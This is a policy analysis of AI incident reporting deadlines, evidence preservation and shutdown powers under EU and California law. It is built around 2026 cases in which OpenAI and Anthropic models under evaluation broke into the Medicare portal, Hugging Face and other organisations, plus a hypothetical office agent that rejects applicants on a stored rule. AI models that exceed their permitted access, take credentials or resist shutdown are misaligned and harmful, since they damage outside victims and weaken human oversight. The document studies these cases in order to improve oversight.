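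| What changes, and how often | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days | 10 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of one customer's agent, after every task | 14 | 29 | 71 | 143 | 214 |
| Weights of Cursor's Composer, every 5 hours at the fastest | 5 | 10 | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Scaffold of OpenAI's Codex, every 14 hours on average | 1.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 17 | 26 |
| Scaffold of the office agent, every 7 days | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
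| ChatGPT models under an unchanged name in 2026, every 23 days at the median | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A shorter window would help most in the two rows with the slowest rates of change. If the deadline were two days instead of 15, the chance that OpenAI had already changed a ChatGPT model by the time of the report would fall from 65% to 9%. For a scaffold that changes weekly, the authority would usually receive the report while the version it describes was still in use.

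Even a 24-hour deadline is too long for agent memory and Composer. If a provider reported an incident the next day, the agent would already have added about 14 notes, or Cursor might have replaced Composer's weights five times. No realistic deadline is short enough for the authority to examine such a system unchanged, so it would need a copy that the provider saved at the time of the incident.

The number of updates is also a poor measure of how much a system has changed. Across the 35 versions of Qwen Code that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested, the share of bugs fixed showed no trend, and most notes in an office agent's memory concern ordinary correspondence. A system can also change a great deal and then change back. The online shopping agent described earlier could gain and lose its extra skill within a 15-day window. If it caused the harm when it was most skilled, an inspector who tested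 it on day 15 would find a much weaker agent and might doubt the report.

### How far the frontier moves in 15 days

T usually comes from METR's series of time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) revised the series in January, using 228 tasks, and the doubling time in the revised data depends heavily on the starting year. It is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. A chart by Poleg that uses a later version of METR's data, up to April 2026, gives about 129 days since 2023. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the horizon doubled roughly every four months.

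| Doubling time | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days | 10 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months (122 days) | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 8.9% |
| 89 days | 0.8% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% | 12.4% |

With METR's longest doubling time, growth over 15 days is about 5%. The choice of T therefore has a limited effect, since growth over the longest window is between 5% and 12%.

METR could not measure 12% growth in a model's time horizon. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729 minutes. Growth of 12% would raise the estimate to about 360 minutes, well within that range. When METR revised its tasks and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although GPT-5 had not changed. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take.

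The longest time horizons are the least certain. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that level. In March, METR also found that a modelling assumption had inflated the values of recent models by up to 20%. Correcting for this gives slower growth, so the 89-day doubling time is probably a little too short.

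A more basic problem with applying T to an incident report is that T describes a line through successive models, each placed at its release date, and a deployed system does not move along this line. Poleg's chart, for instance, shows the longest horizon that any model had reached by each date. If the software firm keeps the same licensed model in its office agent for a year, the longest horizon may grow eightfold while the agent's model does not improve. Background growth is therefore a poor measure of how much the reported system has changed. It is a better measure of how much more other systems could do by the time an authority acts. If a new model has just carried out a ten-hour hacking task and its developer reports this after 15 days, the best model available by then might manage a task of about eleven hours.

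Even that overstates how smooth the growth is, because the frontier moves only when a company releases a better model. In METR's January table, the horizon increased by 50% from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. If every advance were that large and the horizon doubled every four months, an advance would come about every 71 days, and about a fifth of 15-day windows would contain one. No single window would show the 9% growth in the table, which is an average over windows with and without an advance.

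A single change to a deployed system can have an even larger effect. In AISI's tests, for example, a bigger token budget made the hacking tasks a system could complete seven times longer. The growth trend is therefore a weak argument for short reporting windows. A better argument is that a provider or customer may make one large change in the days after an incident without the authority knowing.

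### The Medicare portal

The table of windows assumed that developers notice incidents immediately. Several incidents in 2026 have dates that make it possible to check this.

Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching government spending on medicines gained access to non-public parts of the portal. According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI was running the model, an experimental one it did not intend to release, in internal training and evaluation without all the safeguards of its public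 products.

OpenAI did not notice the access at the time. It found it only because the Hugging Face attack in July prompted it to search its billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which relies on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. That makes the detection delay about 55 days.

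OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the Guardian and OpenAI's own post, explains that OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation first so it could give a detailed account.

The agency's response also took time. Its staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on the afternoon of 11 September. They began checking the claim on Monday 14 September, after the weekend, and confirmed the weakness in the portal a day later. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The whole delay, counted to that first contact, was:

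L = 55 + 29 + 12 = 96 days

Over 96 days, the office agent's provider would have released about 14 versions of its scaffold, and OpenAI would have changed a typical ChatGPT model about four times. The frontier would have grown by 73% if it doubled every four months, and would have more than doubled at METR's doubling time of 89 days. In Australian time the access happened early on 19 June, so some day counts are a day shorter.

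Australia set no reporting deadline, so the 29 days are the time OpenAI took to report. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that disclosing such incidents was voluntary, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a summary of a Reuters report by the Czech broadcaster ČT24. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did.

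OpenAI's first report was inaccurate even though the company had waited to send it. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its public statement later that month, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), gave more detail, and IT-Online's account of the statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

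### The Hugging Face attack

The attack that led OpenAI to search its records was a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Tom's Hardware dates to the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July and told the police, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

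OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask about the attack, still unaware that its own models had carried it out. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating a related breach of its internal systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face for help with stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident. It announced this on 21 July. The dates come from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison.

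OpenAI therefore took nine days to discover its part in the attack and one day to disclose it. A 15-day window from discovery would have ended on 4 August, and the Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, if it applied, would have ended on 25 July. OpenAI disclosed well within both, so a shorter limit would not have led to earlier disclosure.

The nine days may understate the delay. Mission Local (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, at least 41 days before the attack. It is hard to judge how clearly that activity pointed to the attack. The outside researchers OpenAI invited to investigate could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

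This attack also came from a test. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were undergoing an internal evaluation of hacking ability, with reduced refusals, and took the evaluation's solutions from Hugging Face's production database. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been available to ChatGPT users since 9 July. Another was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

The case therefore involved a released model but not a released system, so the attack may not show how the product behaves. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's production scaffold and system prompt. This is the company's own measurement, but it fits the evidence that a scaffold can change a model's behavior as much as new weights can.

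OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the attack and restricted access to it. Keeping a copy made later examination possible, which no reporting deadline could have done. An investigator given access months later could in principle examine the same weights, however many newer models OpenAI had trained since.

### Anthropic's tests and other late discoveries

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The disclosure came 91 to 120 days after the first of these evaluations, depending on its date in April. Without the date Anthropic first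 noticed a breach, it is impossible to tell how much of that time passed before detection and how much was due to investigation or reluctance to disclose.

| Case | Incident | Developer learned of it | Developer gave notice | Detection delay | Learning to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the agency | About 55 days | About 29 days |
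| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public | 9 days | Up to 1 day |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | — | 30 July, to the public | 91 to 120 days together with the next column | — |

Other incidents in 2026 took about as long to become public. Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed only in September that its models had broken into RubyGems, an online coding service, earlier in the year. Transluce, an AI oversight lab, found that OpenAI's models had tried in May to break into a university's digital library and a public data site. Mission Local described another May case, in which Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had taken over a German website. Outsiders brought these May incidents to light three months or more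 after they happened.

These cases show how late a developer can notice what its models have done. They are not evidence of how fast a released system changes before a report arrives, because the systems were under test. They may also give a poor estimate of detection delays for products, because a model in an automated test has no customers to complain about it. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery helped OpenAI recognise that problem within about three days.

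But complaints come quickly only when somebody can see the harm. Hugging Face noticed the intruder on its own servers within days. Services Australia apparently noticed nothing for 84 days, until OpenAI told it. A deployed agent that quietly copied files or rejected applicants on a bad rule would be more like the Medicare case. The sample is also biased, because the table includes only incidents that somebody eventually found. Detection delays for undiscovered incidents are longer and still growing. OpenAI is still looking, and Kwon told the Australian hearing that its review would go back to November 2025.

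### Whether anyone had to report these incidents

California received no mandatory report on the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

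KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why SB 53 did not apply. The attack killed or injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The first reason is solid, but Arnold and Llerena's analysis casts doubt on the second. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Medicare or Anthropic cases either, so the harm requirement would probably have excluded them.

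At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A lack of reports would look the same whether companies had nothing to report or were ignoring the law.

No formal report to the AI Office about any of the three incidents is publicly known, though the office may have received reports that it has not made public. The only known disclosures are the briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the European Commission, and voluntary briefings have no deadline or required contents.

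The length of the legal window hardly mattered for these incidents, because no window opened in California and Australia had none. OpenAI was not obliged to disclose the Hugging Face attack but did so quickly, five days after the victim made it public. It was slow to disclose the Medicare access, which nobody outside the company knew about at the time.

### Shorter windows or earlier detection

One objection to the 15-day window is that weekly scaffold changes and monthly model updates may replace the system before a report arrives. Another view is that most of the delay comes before the window opens. Because L is a sum, saving a day in any part of it helps an authority equally, so it matters which parts take the most days. The table recalculates the Medicare case under different assumptions. Each row keeps the 12 days that Services Australia took to contact OpenAI, and the growth column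 uses a four-month doubling time.

| Assumption | Detection | Reporting | Response | L | Weekly updates missed | Background growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 55 | 29 | 12 | 96 days | 14 | 73% |
| A 15-day limit, used in full | 55 | 15 | 12 | 82 days | 12 | 59% |
| A 24-hour limit | 55 | 1 | 12 | 68 days | 10 | 47% |
| Detection within a day, 15-day limit | 1 | 15 | 12 | 28 days | 4 | 17% |
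| Detection within a day, 24-hour limit | 1 | 1 | 12 | 14 days | 2 | 8% |

Because detection was so slow, cutting the reporting limit from 15 days to 24 hours would have shortened the total delay by 17%. Detecting the access within a day would have shortened it by two-thirds, even with the 15-day limit unchanged. In the Hugging Face case, too, nine days passed before discovery and one after it. On this evidence, late detection was a larger problem in 2026 than the length of the reporting limit.

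In the last two rows, however, the developer notices incidents within a day, and the same cut in the reporting limit halves the delay, from 28 days to 14. The length of the window therefore matters more as detection improves. OpenAI may be approaching detection within a day. After the Hugging Face attack, it committed to alerting staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, according to CyberScoop, and it has claimed that its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare access and called in a team for urgent review. If that is right, a 15-day window would become the longest part of a similar delay, slightly longer than the agency's own 12 days. But OpenAI designed that monitoring after the incident and with it in mind, so its performance on an unfamiliar incident is uncertain.

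The Medicare case also supports short windows for a reason unrelated to how fast AI systems change. From 12 August at the latest, OpenAI knew of a weakness in a government server, and the agency responsible for the server did not. Services Australia began to fix it around 14 September, within days of reading the email. For about a month, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. A 24-hour reporting limit would have removed nearly all of that exposure. Earlier detection would not have helped during that month, since OpenAI had already detected the access.

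People usually defend a longer window by saying that investigators need time to establish the facts. This is reasonable when an early report would be mostly guesswork, such as when a provider must find out which of several updates made its agent reject parents. But a warning to the owner of a damaged system needs only a few facts, and OpenAI had those facts weeks before it emailed the owner. The email, sent after 29 days, was still wrong about the credentials.

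Shorter deadlines could penalize companies that look for incidents if the clock starts when a company becomes aware of one. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access because it chose to search billions of old runs. Under such a rule, each incident it found could have started a deadline, while a company that never searched would have faced none. A 24-hour limit would make searching more burdensome without making companies more likely to do it. OpenAI seems to accept part of this point. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Signatories of the Code of Practice are already expected to look for incidents, but a signatory that looks carelessly can still meet every reporting deadline.

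## What authorities do with a report and what can still be stopped

The response to an incident report depends on the law the developer reported under. A national regulator in the EU has seven days to act on a report about a high-risk system. The European Commission can demand the withdrawal of a general-purpose model but has no deadline for doing so, and California's Cal OES cannot order a remedy. The developer can apply the quickest remedies, such as switching off a tool or restoring an earlier version, as soon as it learns of the incident, without waiting for an order.

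### Seven days for a national regulator

Article 73(8) of the EU AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the market surveillance authority to take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving a notification. If a provider uses its whole reporting window, the authority's deadline falls 22 days after the provider became aware of the incident, or 17 days for a death and nine for a failed power grid.

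The seven days start with the first notification, even if it is incomplete, so an authority may have to choose its measures before anyone has established the cause.

The measures come from Article 19 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products already on the market. The article requires authorities to ensure that a product presenting a serious risk is withdrawn, recalled or banned from sale when nothing else would remove the risk. A recall usually means that customers send the goods back, but the EU AI Act's definition also covers disabling a system already in use, which could take minutes if the system runs on its provider's servers.

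A binding order may take longer than seven days because Article 18 of the same regulation gives the company at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure, unless the case is too urgent to wait. After a death, an authority could easily justify skipping that step. In the office-agent case, it would more likely spend the week asking questions and pressing the provider to correct the agent voluntarily.

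The authority may also decide to do nothing. The law allows for this, since authorities must tell the Commission immediately about every serious incident "whether or not they have taken action on it". For breaches of fundamental-rights rules, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, so an equality body would learn of the rejected parents even if the market surveillance authority took no action on the agent.

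### What the Commission can demand

Article 73 has little practical effect before December 2027, but the Commission's power to demand changes to general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the EU AI Act's *Article 93*. The European Commission's *Article 93*, which includes the Omnibus's amendments, lists three things that the Commission may request of a provider:

- compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation
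- mitigation of a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

Under Article 101, a provider that does not comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first item on the list leaves out Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission could fine a provider for breaking that duty, but it could not use this item to demand an overdue report. It would have to ask for the facts under its general power to request information, described in the European Commission's *Article 91*.

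An inquiry into a reported incident would probably begin with such questions and continue with an evaluation. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model through its API or to its source code. It needs an evaluation before it can request mitigation. Article 93 does not require one for a withdrawal or recall, which are harsher measures but need only be necessary and appropriate. The AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, which is probably the fastest route when a company cooperates.

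Article 93 sets no time limit for any of these steps. If an evaluation took two months, a ChatGPT model that changed every 23 days would change two or three times before the experts finished. The AI Office would have to ask OpenAI to keep the original version available so that the experts could test the one the complaint was about.

### What Cal OES can do

Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report from a frontier developer, and it may review reports from the public. Section 22757.13, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets no deadline for the review. Developers file through a confidential channel on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES or the state's attorney general can then pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. Before doing so, they must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public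 safety, national security or the developer's own cybersecurity. The list of recipients does not include other AI developers.

The public learns very little, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first one may be almost empty, since even the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. If Cal OES has reviewed only one or two incidents in a year, it will have to describe them vaguely to avoid revealing which company was involved.

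SB 53's reporting section does not allow Cal OES to order a developer to change, restrict or switch off a model. The legislature found, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The section provides for monitoring, but any response has to rest on other laws. For example, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A lawsuit may hold a company responsible for past attacks, but it is too slow to stop an agent in the days after an incident.

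### California's proposed shutdown power

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a "kill switch" into their systems. In September 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside organisations, he asked state agencies how to require such a switch and how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those attacks (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

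*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* appeared on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from Cal OES and four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The document recommends that companies report more kinds of safety incident and that the deadline for reporting critical ones fall from 15 days to 48 hours. It also recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

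Developers would remain responsible for containing their own models. The state could order a shutdown only if an AI system posed an imminent danger that its developer "cannot or will not" contain (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan gives threats to life and major cyberattacks as examples of such a danger (*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*). A shutdown order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court.

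According to Al Bayan, each developer would also have to work with its cloud providers to prepare a shutdown procedure that covers stopping training runs, disabling agents and restricting access to the model. Independent specialists would test the procedure regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy itself to other servers. These preparations may matter more than the order, because a developer that has never rehearsed a shutdown may not manage one within a day.

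None of this is law yet. Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned an executive order so that state agencies could prepare for them. He hoped for a special legislative session, which would let the laws take effect immediately. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, told KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that this was unlikely, because the new legislature would meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January. Xavier Becerra becomes governor that day and has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". A bill passed in the regular 2027 session would normally take effect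 in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent.

The argument for a shutdown power is that a company under commercial pressure may dispute a danger that others can see. The incidents of 2026 do little to test this argument. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself deactivated the research prototype, so the state would have had no grounds for an order. The main argument against the power is that a wrongly ordered shutdown of a widely used model would cut off millions of people and many businesses, and the order would stand during the appeal. The report accepts that a complete shutdown should be a last resort.

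The proposal would not help with harms like the one in the office-agent example. CalMatters notes that the report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out automated discrimination.

### Preserving evidence in a system that keeps changing

Whoever acts on a report needs to know what went wrong, and fixing a system can destroy the evidence. To protect that evidence, Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system. The provider does not need their permission, so it could change the system the same day it informs them. California's reporting section has no comparable rule.

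The ban does not stop an agent with memory from altering itself. A single rewrite can erase nearly all of its notes, as happened in one of the memory experiments, so the provider has to switch the agent off or save a copy of it to preserve them.

Storing an exact copy of a faulty agent also lets a software company repair the live one the same day without destroying evidence. Air accident investigators don't have this option because there is only one wreck to examine. The table shows what the copy must contain.

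| Part | What to save | Why the name and version number are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The checkpoint, and a record of which checkpoint answered which request | One model name can cover several sets of weights |
| Scaffold | Code, system prompt, tool permissions and computing budget, as this customer had them | Providers often release changes to some customers first |
| Memory | The customer's whole store, with dates and the earlier wording of any note the agent has rewritten | Each customer's store is different, and it changes without a release |
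| Logs | Inputs, retrieved notes, reasoning traces, tool calls and the tools' answers | Outside suppliers can change their tools, so the old answers may exist nowhere else |

Saving weights is a fairly small burden. If one checkpoint takes up a terabyte, the 72 versions of Composer that Cursor could release in 15 days would take up 72 terabytes, a modest amount for a company that trains models. Scaffold code takes up far less space, and most software firms already keep every version of their code. Logs are harder to keep because they are large and contain a lot of personal information.

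Ezell and colleagues group the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, each of which requires different evidence. In the office-agent case, the system factor is a scaffold that lets the agent store a preference without recording which post it applies to. An investigator could find this in the code. The contextual factor is the recruiter's remark, which only the logs contain. The cognitive error is that the agent generalized from one urgent post to all posts. An investigator can establish this only by comparing the remark with the note.

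With a complete copy, an investigator can also run experiments. She gives the saved agent the day 0 applications again, then removes the note about employment gaps and repeats the test. If the rejections stop, the note caused them. She has to run each version many times, because a language model's output varies even when nothing has changed. If the faulty agent rejects a given parent in 10% of runs, a single run will probably miss the fault, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.9^20).

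Logs often disappear before anyone asks for them. Anthropic's default of 30 days, which Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025, would be too short for a case like the Medicare access, which OpenAI took about 55 days to notice. With that default, the logs would have been gone for 25 days by then. A company can exempt logs from deletion once it learns of an incident, so the minimum is:

retention period ≥ detection delay

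The Code's tenth recital warns that information can be lost or overwritten. Because nobody knows in advance how long an incident will take to detect, this implies that signatories must save information before they have any reason to think they will need it. The Code requires them to keep what they have gathered on a serious incident for at least five years, but that does not help if they deleted the logs before they knew about the incident. The EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which would have been enough in the Medicare case, but the Omnibus has postponed this duty too.

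The strongest objection to long retention is privacy. An office agent's logs contain people's letters, calendars and job applications, and a thief would find far more in six months of logs than in one month's. One compromise would be to keep the logs on the customer's own servers and release them only for an investigation. That protects the data, but the customer, who may share the blame for the incident, would control the evidence.

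### What a report can still prevent

A report can only help prevent harm that has not happened yet. The table sorts that harm into four groups. The times for the GPT-4o rollback and for release intervals come from the evidence above on weights and scaffolds, and the others are rough estimates.

| Harm still to come | Remedy | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same copy does it again | Remove a tool, roll back, or delete notes from memory | Minutes to remove a tool or delete one note; about a day for the GPT-4o rollback |
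| Other customers' copies do it | Update the scaffold for everyone and search the other memories | From the next request for a scaffold on the provider's servers; days for the search |
| Another developer's system fails in the same way | Warn the other developers | Hours to send, but possibly weeks to learn the cause |
| The developer's next release has the same fault | Add a test, change the training, or delay the release | Before the next release: 7 days for the office agent's scaffold, about 23 for a ChatGPT model |

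Stopping the same copy from causing more harm requires a remedy that fits the fault. A rollback restores old weights or an old scaffold, so it works when an update caused the problem. It would not help in the office-agent case, because the agent was already running the day 0 scaffold when it loaded the recruiter's note and rejected the parents, and the note would still be in memory. The old scaffold might also no longer work, because the database supplier has since changed its search function.

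Removing a tool is cruder than deleting the note from the agent's memory, but more dependable. An agent that cannot open the applicant database cannot screen anyone, whatever its memory contains. The customer loses screening until the provider finds the cause, but can still use the agent for letters and calendars. Deleting the note would let the agent keep screening, but the provider would also have to remove the records of earlier screenings, after copying them for the investigation, or the mistaken rule could return.

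Finding the same fault in other copies takes longer. Suppose the provider has 500 customers and each agent has 2,000 notes. The notes have no standard wording, so a search for "employment gaps" would miss some. A language model could read all one million notes. At 50 tokens each, they come to 50 million tokens, as much as AISI allowed for a single hacking task in its larger test. The provider could finish this within a day or two if it had access to every agent's notes. But some customers may keep the notes on their own servers or forbid the provider to read them, and the provider can only ask those customers to check the notes themselves.

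An authority can add the most by recognising that another developer has the same problem, which the reporting company can't learn from its own report. For example, Microsoft could repair EchoLeak, the email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, but any office assistant that reads incoming email might have a similar weakness. Article 73(11) requires that the Commission be notified of serious incidents immediately, so one office in Brussels could recognise a pattern across countries and companies. California's law sets out no way for Cal OES to alert other developers.

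Such a warning might have helped in 2026. If Anthropic had noticed the first breach by its models at once and reported it, an authority could have advised every developer to check its test environments at least two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But attackers also learn from a warning where to look. An authority that knew of an unpatched flaw like EchoLeak would have to choose between telling a few companies privately and telling everyone.

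A report helps less with the developer's next release because the relevant information arrives late. Under the Code, the root cause analysis might not arrive until day 144, as in the earlier example. By then, a ChatGPT model that changed every 23 days would have changed six times. The developer has to prevent the next fault itself, as OpenAI tried to do when it promised tests for flattery and Cursor did when it changed Composer's reward.

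### What no report can undo

Some harm, most clearly a death, is complete before the report is sent. Leaked data cannot be recalled either, but a quick warning can reduce the damage. Hugging Face cancelled its stolen credentials within days, so whoever had them could no longer use them. Other harm stays reversible for a while. For example, a rejected applicant can be reconsidered until somebody else gets the job. The value of an early report therefore depends on how fast circumstances outside the AI system change, as well as on how fast the system itself changes.

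Anyone who has downloaded a published model can run it on their own computers without the developer's monitoring, and a recall order has no effect on those copies. According to Al Bayan, the Californian report acknowledges that it is hard to disable models already running on independent outside servers. A shutdown order could stop a company from serving its own model, but open models like Kimi K2.5 would go on working wherever people had installed them.

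Stolen weights can spread just as freely, and a thief can copy a terabyte in about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. The Code gives a signatory five days to report the theft, and even a 24-hour limit would run out long after the thief had finished. The report can still help police pursue the thieves and help likely targets prepare. Authorities also learn from it that the safeguards on the developer's own service no longer protect anyone from that model.

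Skill files and scaffolds are smaller and easier to copy, and people can share a skill folder in seconds. If somebody published a skill that made agents much better at breaking into networks, the hosting site could take it down, but people who had already downloaded it would keep it. The same is true of a scaffold with open code, such as the one from the Strands team. In these cases, the most useful part of a report is a description of what the files make possible, so that defenders can fix the weaknesses the files exploit.

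### The office agent after day 15

The provider of the office agent sends its report on day 15. We assume that Article 73 applies, that the recruiter made her remark three weeks before day 0, and that the provider deletes its logs after 30 days. The market surveillance authority informs the Commission and the national equality body and asks the provider to save everything it has.

The weights, the day 0 scaffold, the logs of the rejections and the dated note in memory all survive, so an investigator can run the saved agent with and without the note to prove that it caused the rejections. But the log of the recruiter's remark disappeared on day 9, six days before the report. Without that log, the investigator cannot prove whether the recruiter limited her wish to one urgent post or spoke loosely, so the customer and the provider can each blame the other.

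On day 16, after copying the memory, the provider removes the agent's access to the applicant database. It then deletes the note and the records of the screenings that followed it. The provider also searches its other customers' memories and finds two similar notes, neither of which has yet affected an application. The third weekly update, on day 21, makes the agent record which post a preference belongs to and ask before applying it to another. The authority, whose seven days end on day 22, accepts these corrections and issues no order.

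The report has probably prevented harm at the two other customers, and it may prompt other companies to check how their agents store preferences. It has done less for the people the agent rejected. Between day 0 and day 16, the agent screened applicants for three more posts. The customer reopens two of them and reconsiders the rejected parents, but the third went to somebody else on day 12.

The provider could have removed the database access on the afternoon of day 0, when the first applicant complained, and the agent would have screened nobody for those three posts. Article 73(6) does not clearly require this, because its duty to take corrective action begins "following the reporting". Other parts of the EU AI Act may require a provider to act sooner. Waiting until day 15 gave the engineers time to establish the cause, but they could have switched off the screening without knowing it.

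## Rules that act before an incident, and proposals for faster reports

The office agent's fault began three weeks before day 0, when the agent stored the recruiter's remark, but the provider's duty to report began only after the rejections. Other rules apply earlier, when a system changes. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must reassess a model before releasing a material change. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and California's SB 53 requires a public report on a "substantially modified" model. These rules work best when a developer changes the weights on purpose, and probably none of them would have caught the recruiter's note.

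### When the Code requires a new assessment

Before a signatory of the Code releases one of the most advanced models, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, in the Future of Life Institute edition, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. Examples include further training that materially changes what the model can do, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model.

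The time allowed depends on who made the change. If the signatory deliberately changes the model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish a full risk assessment before it puts the change on the market. In all other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. For example, a signatory that adds a web browser to its own agent must test the agent before release if the browser makes a material difference, but if a customer adds the browser, the signatory doesn't have to test the agent until after it learns of the change.

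Appendix 3.4 of the Code gives 20 business days, or about four weeks, as a suitable period for most evaluations. The median time between changes to OpenAI's ChatGPT models was 23 days in 2026, and Cursor could replace Composer's weights 134 times in four weeks. Signatories can reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, but nobody could run the full process for every release at that pace. For most releases, developers will therefore rely on their own judgement that the change is not material.

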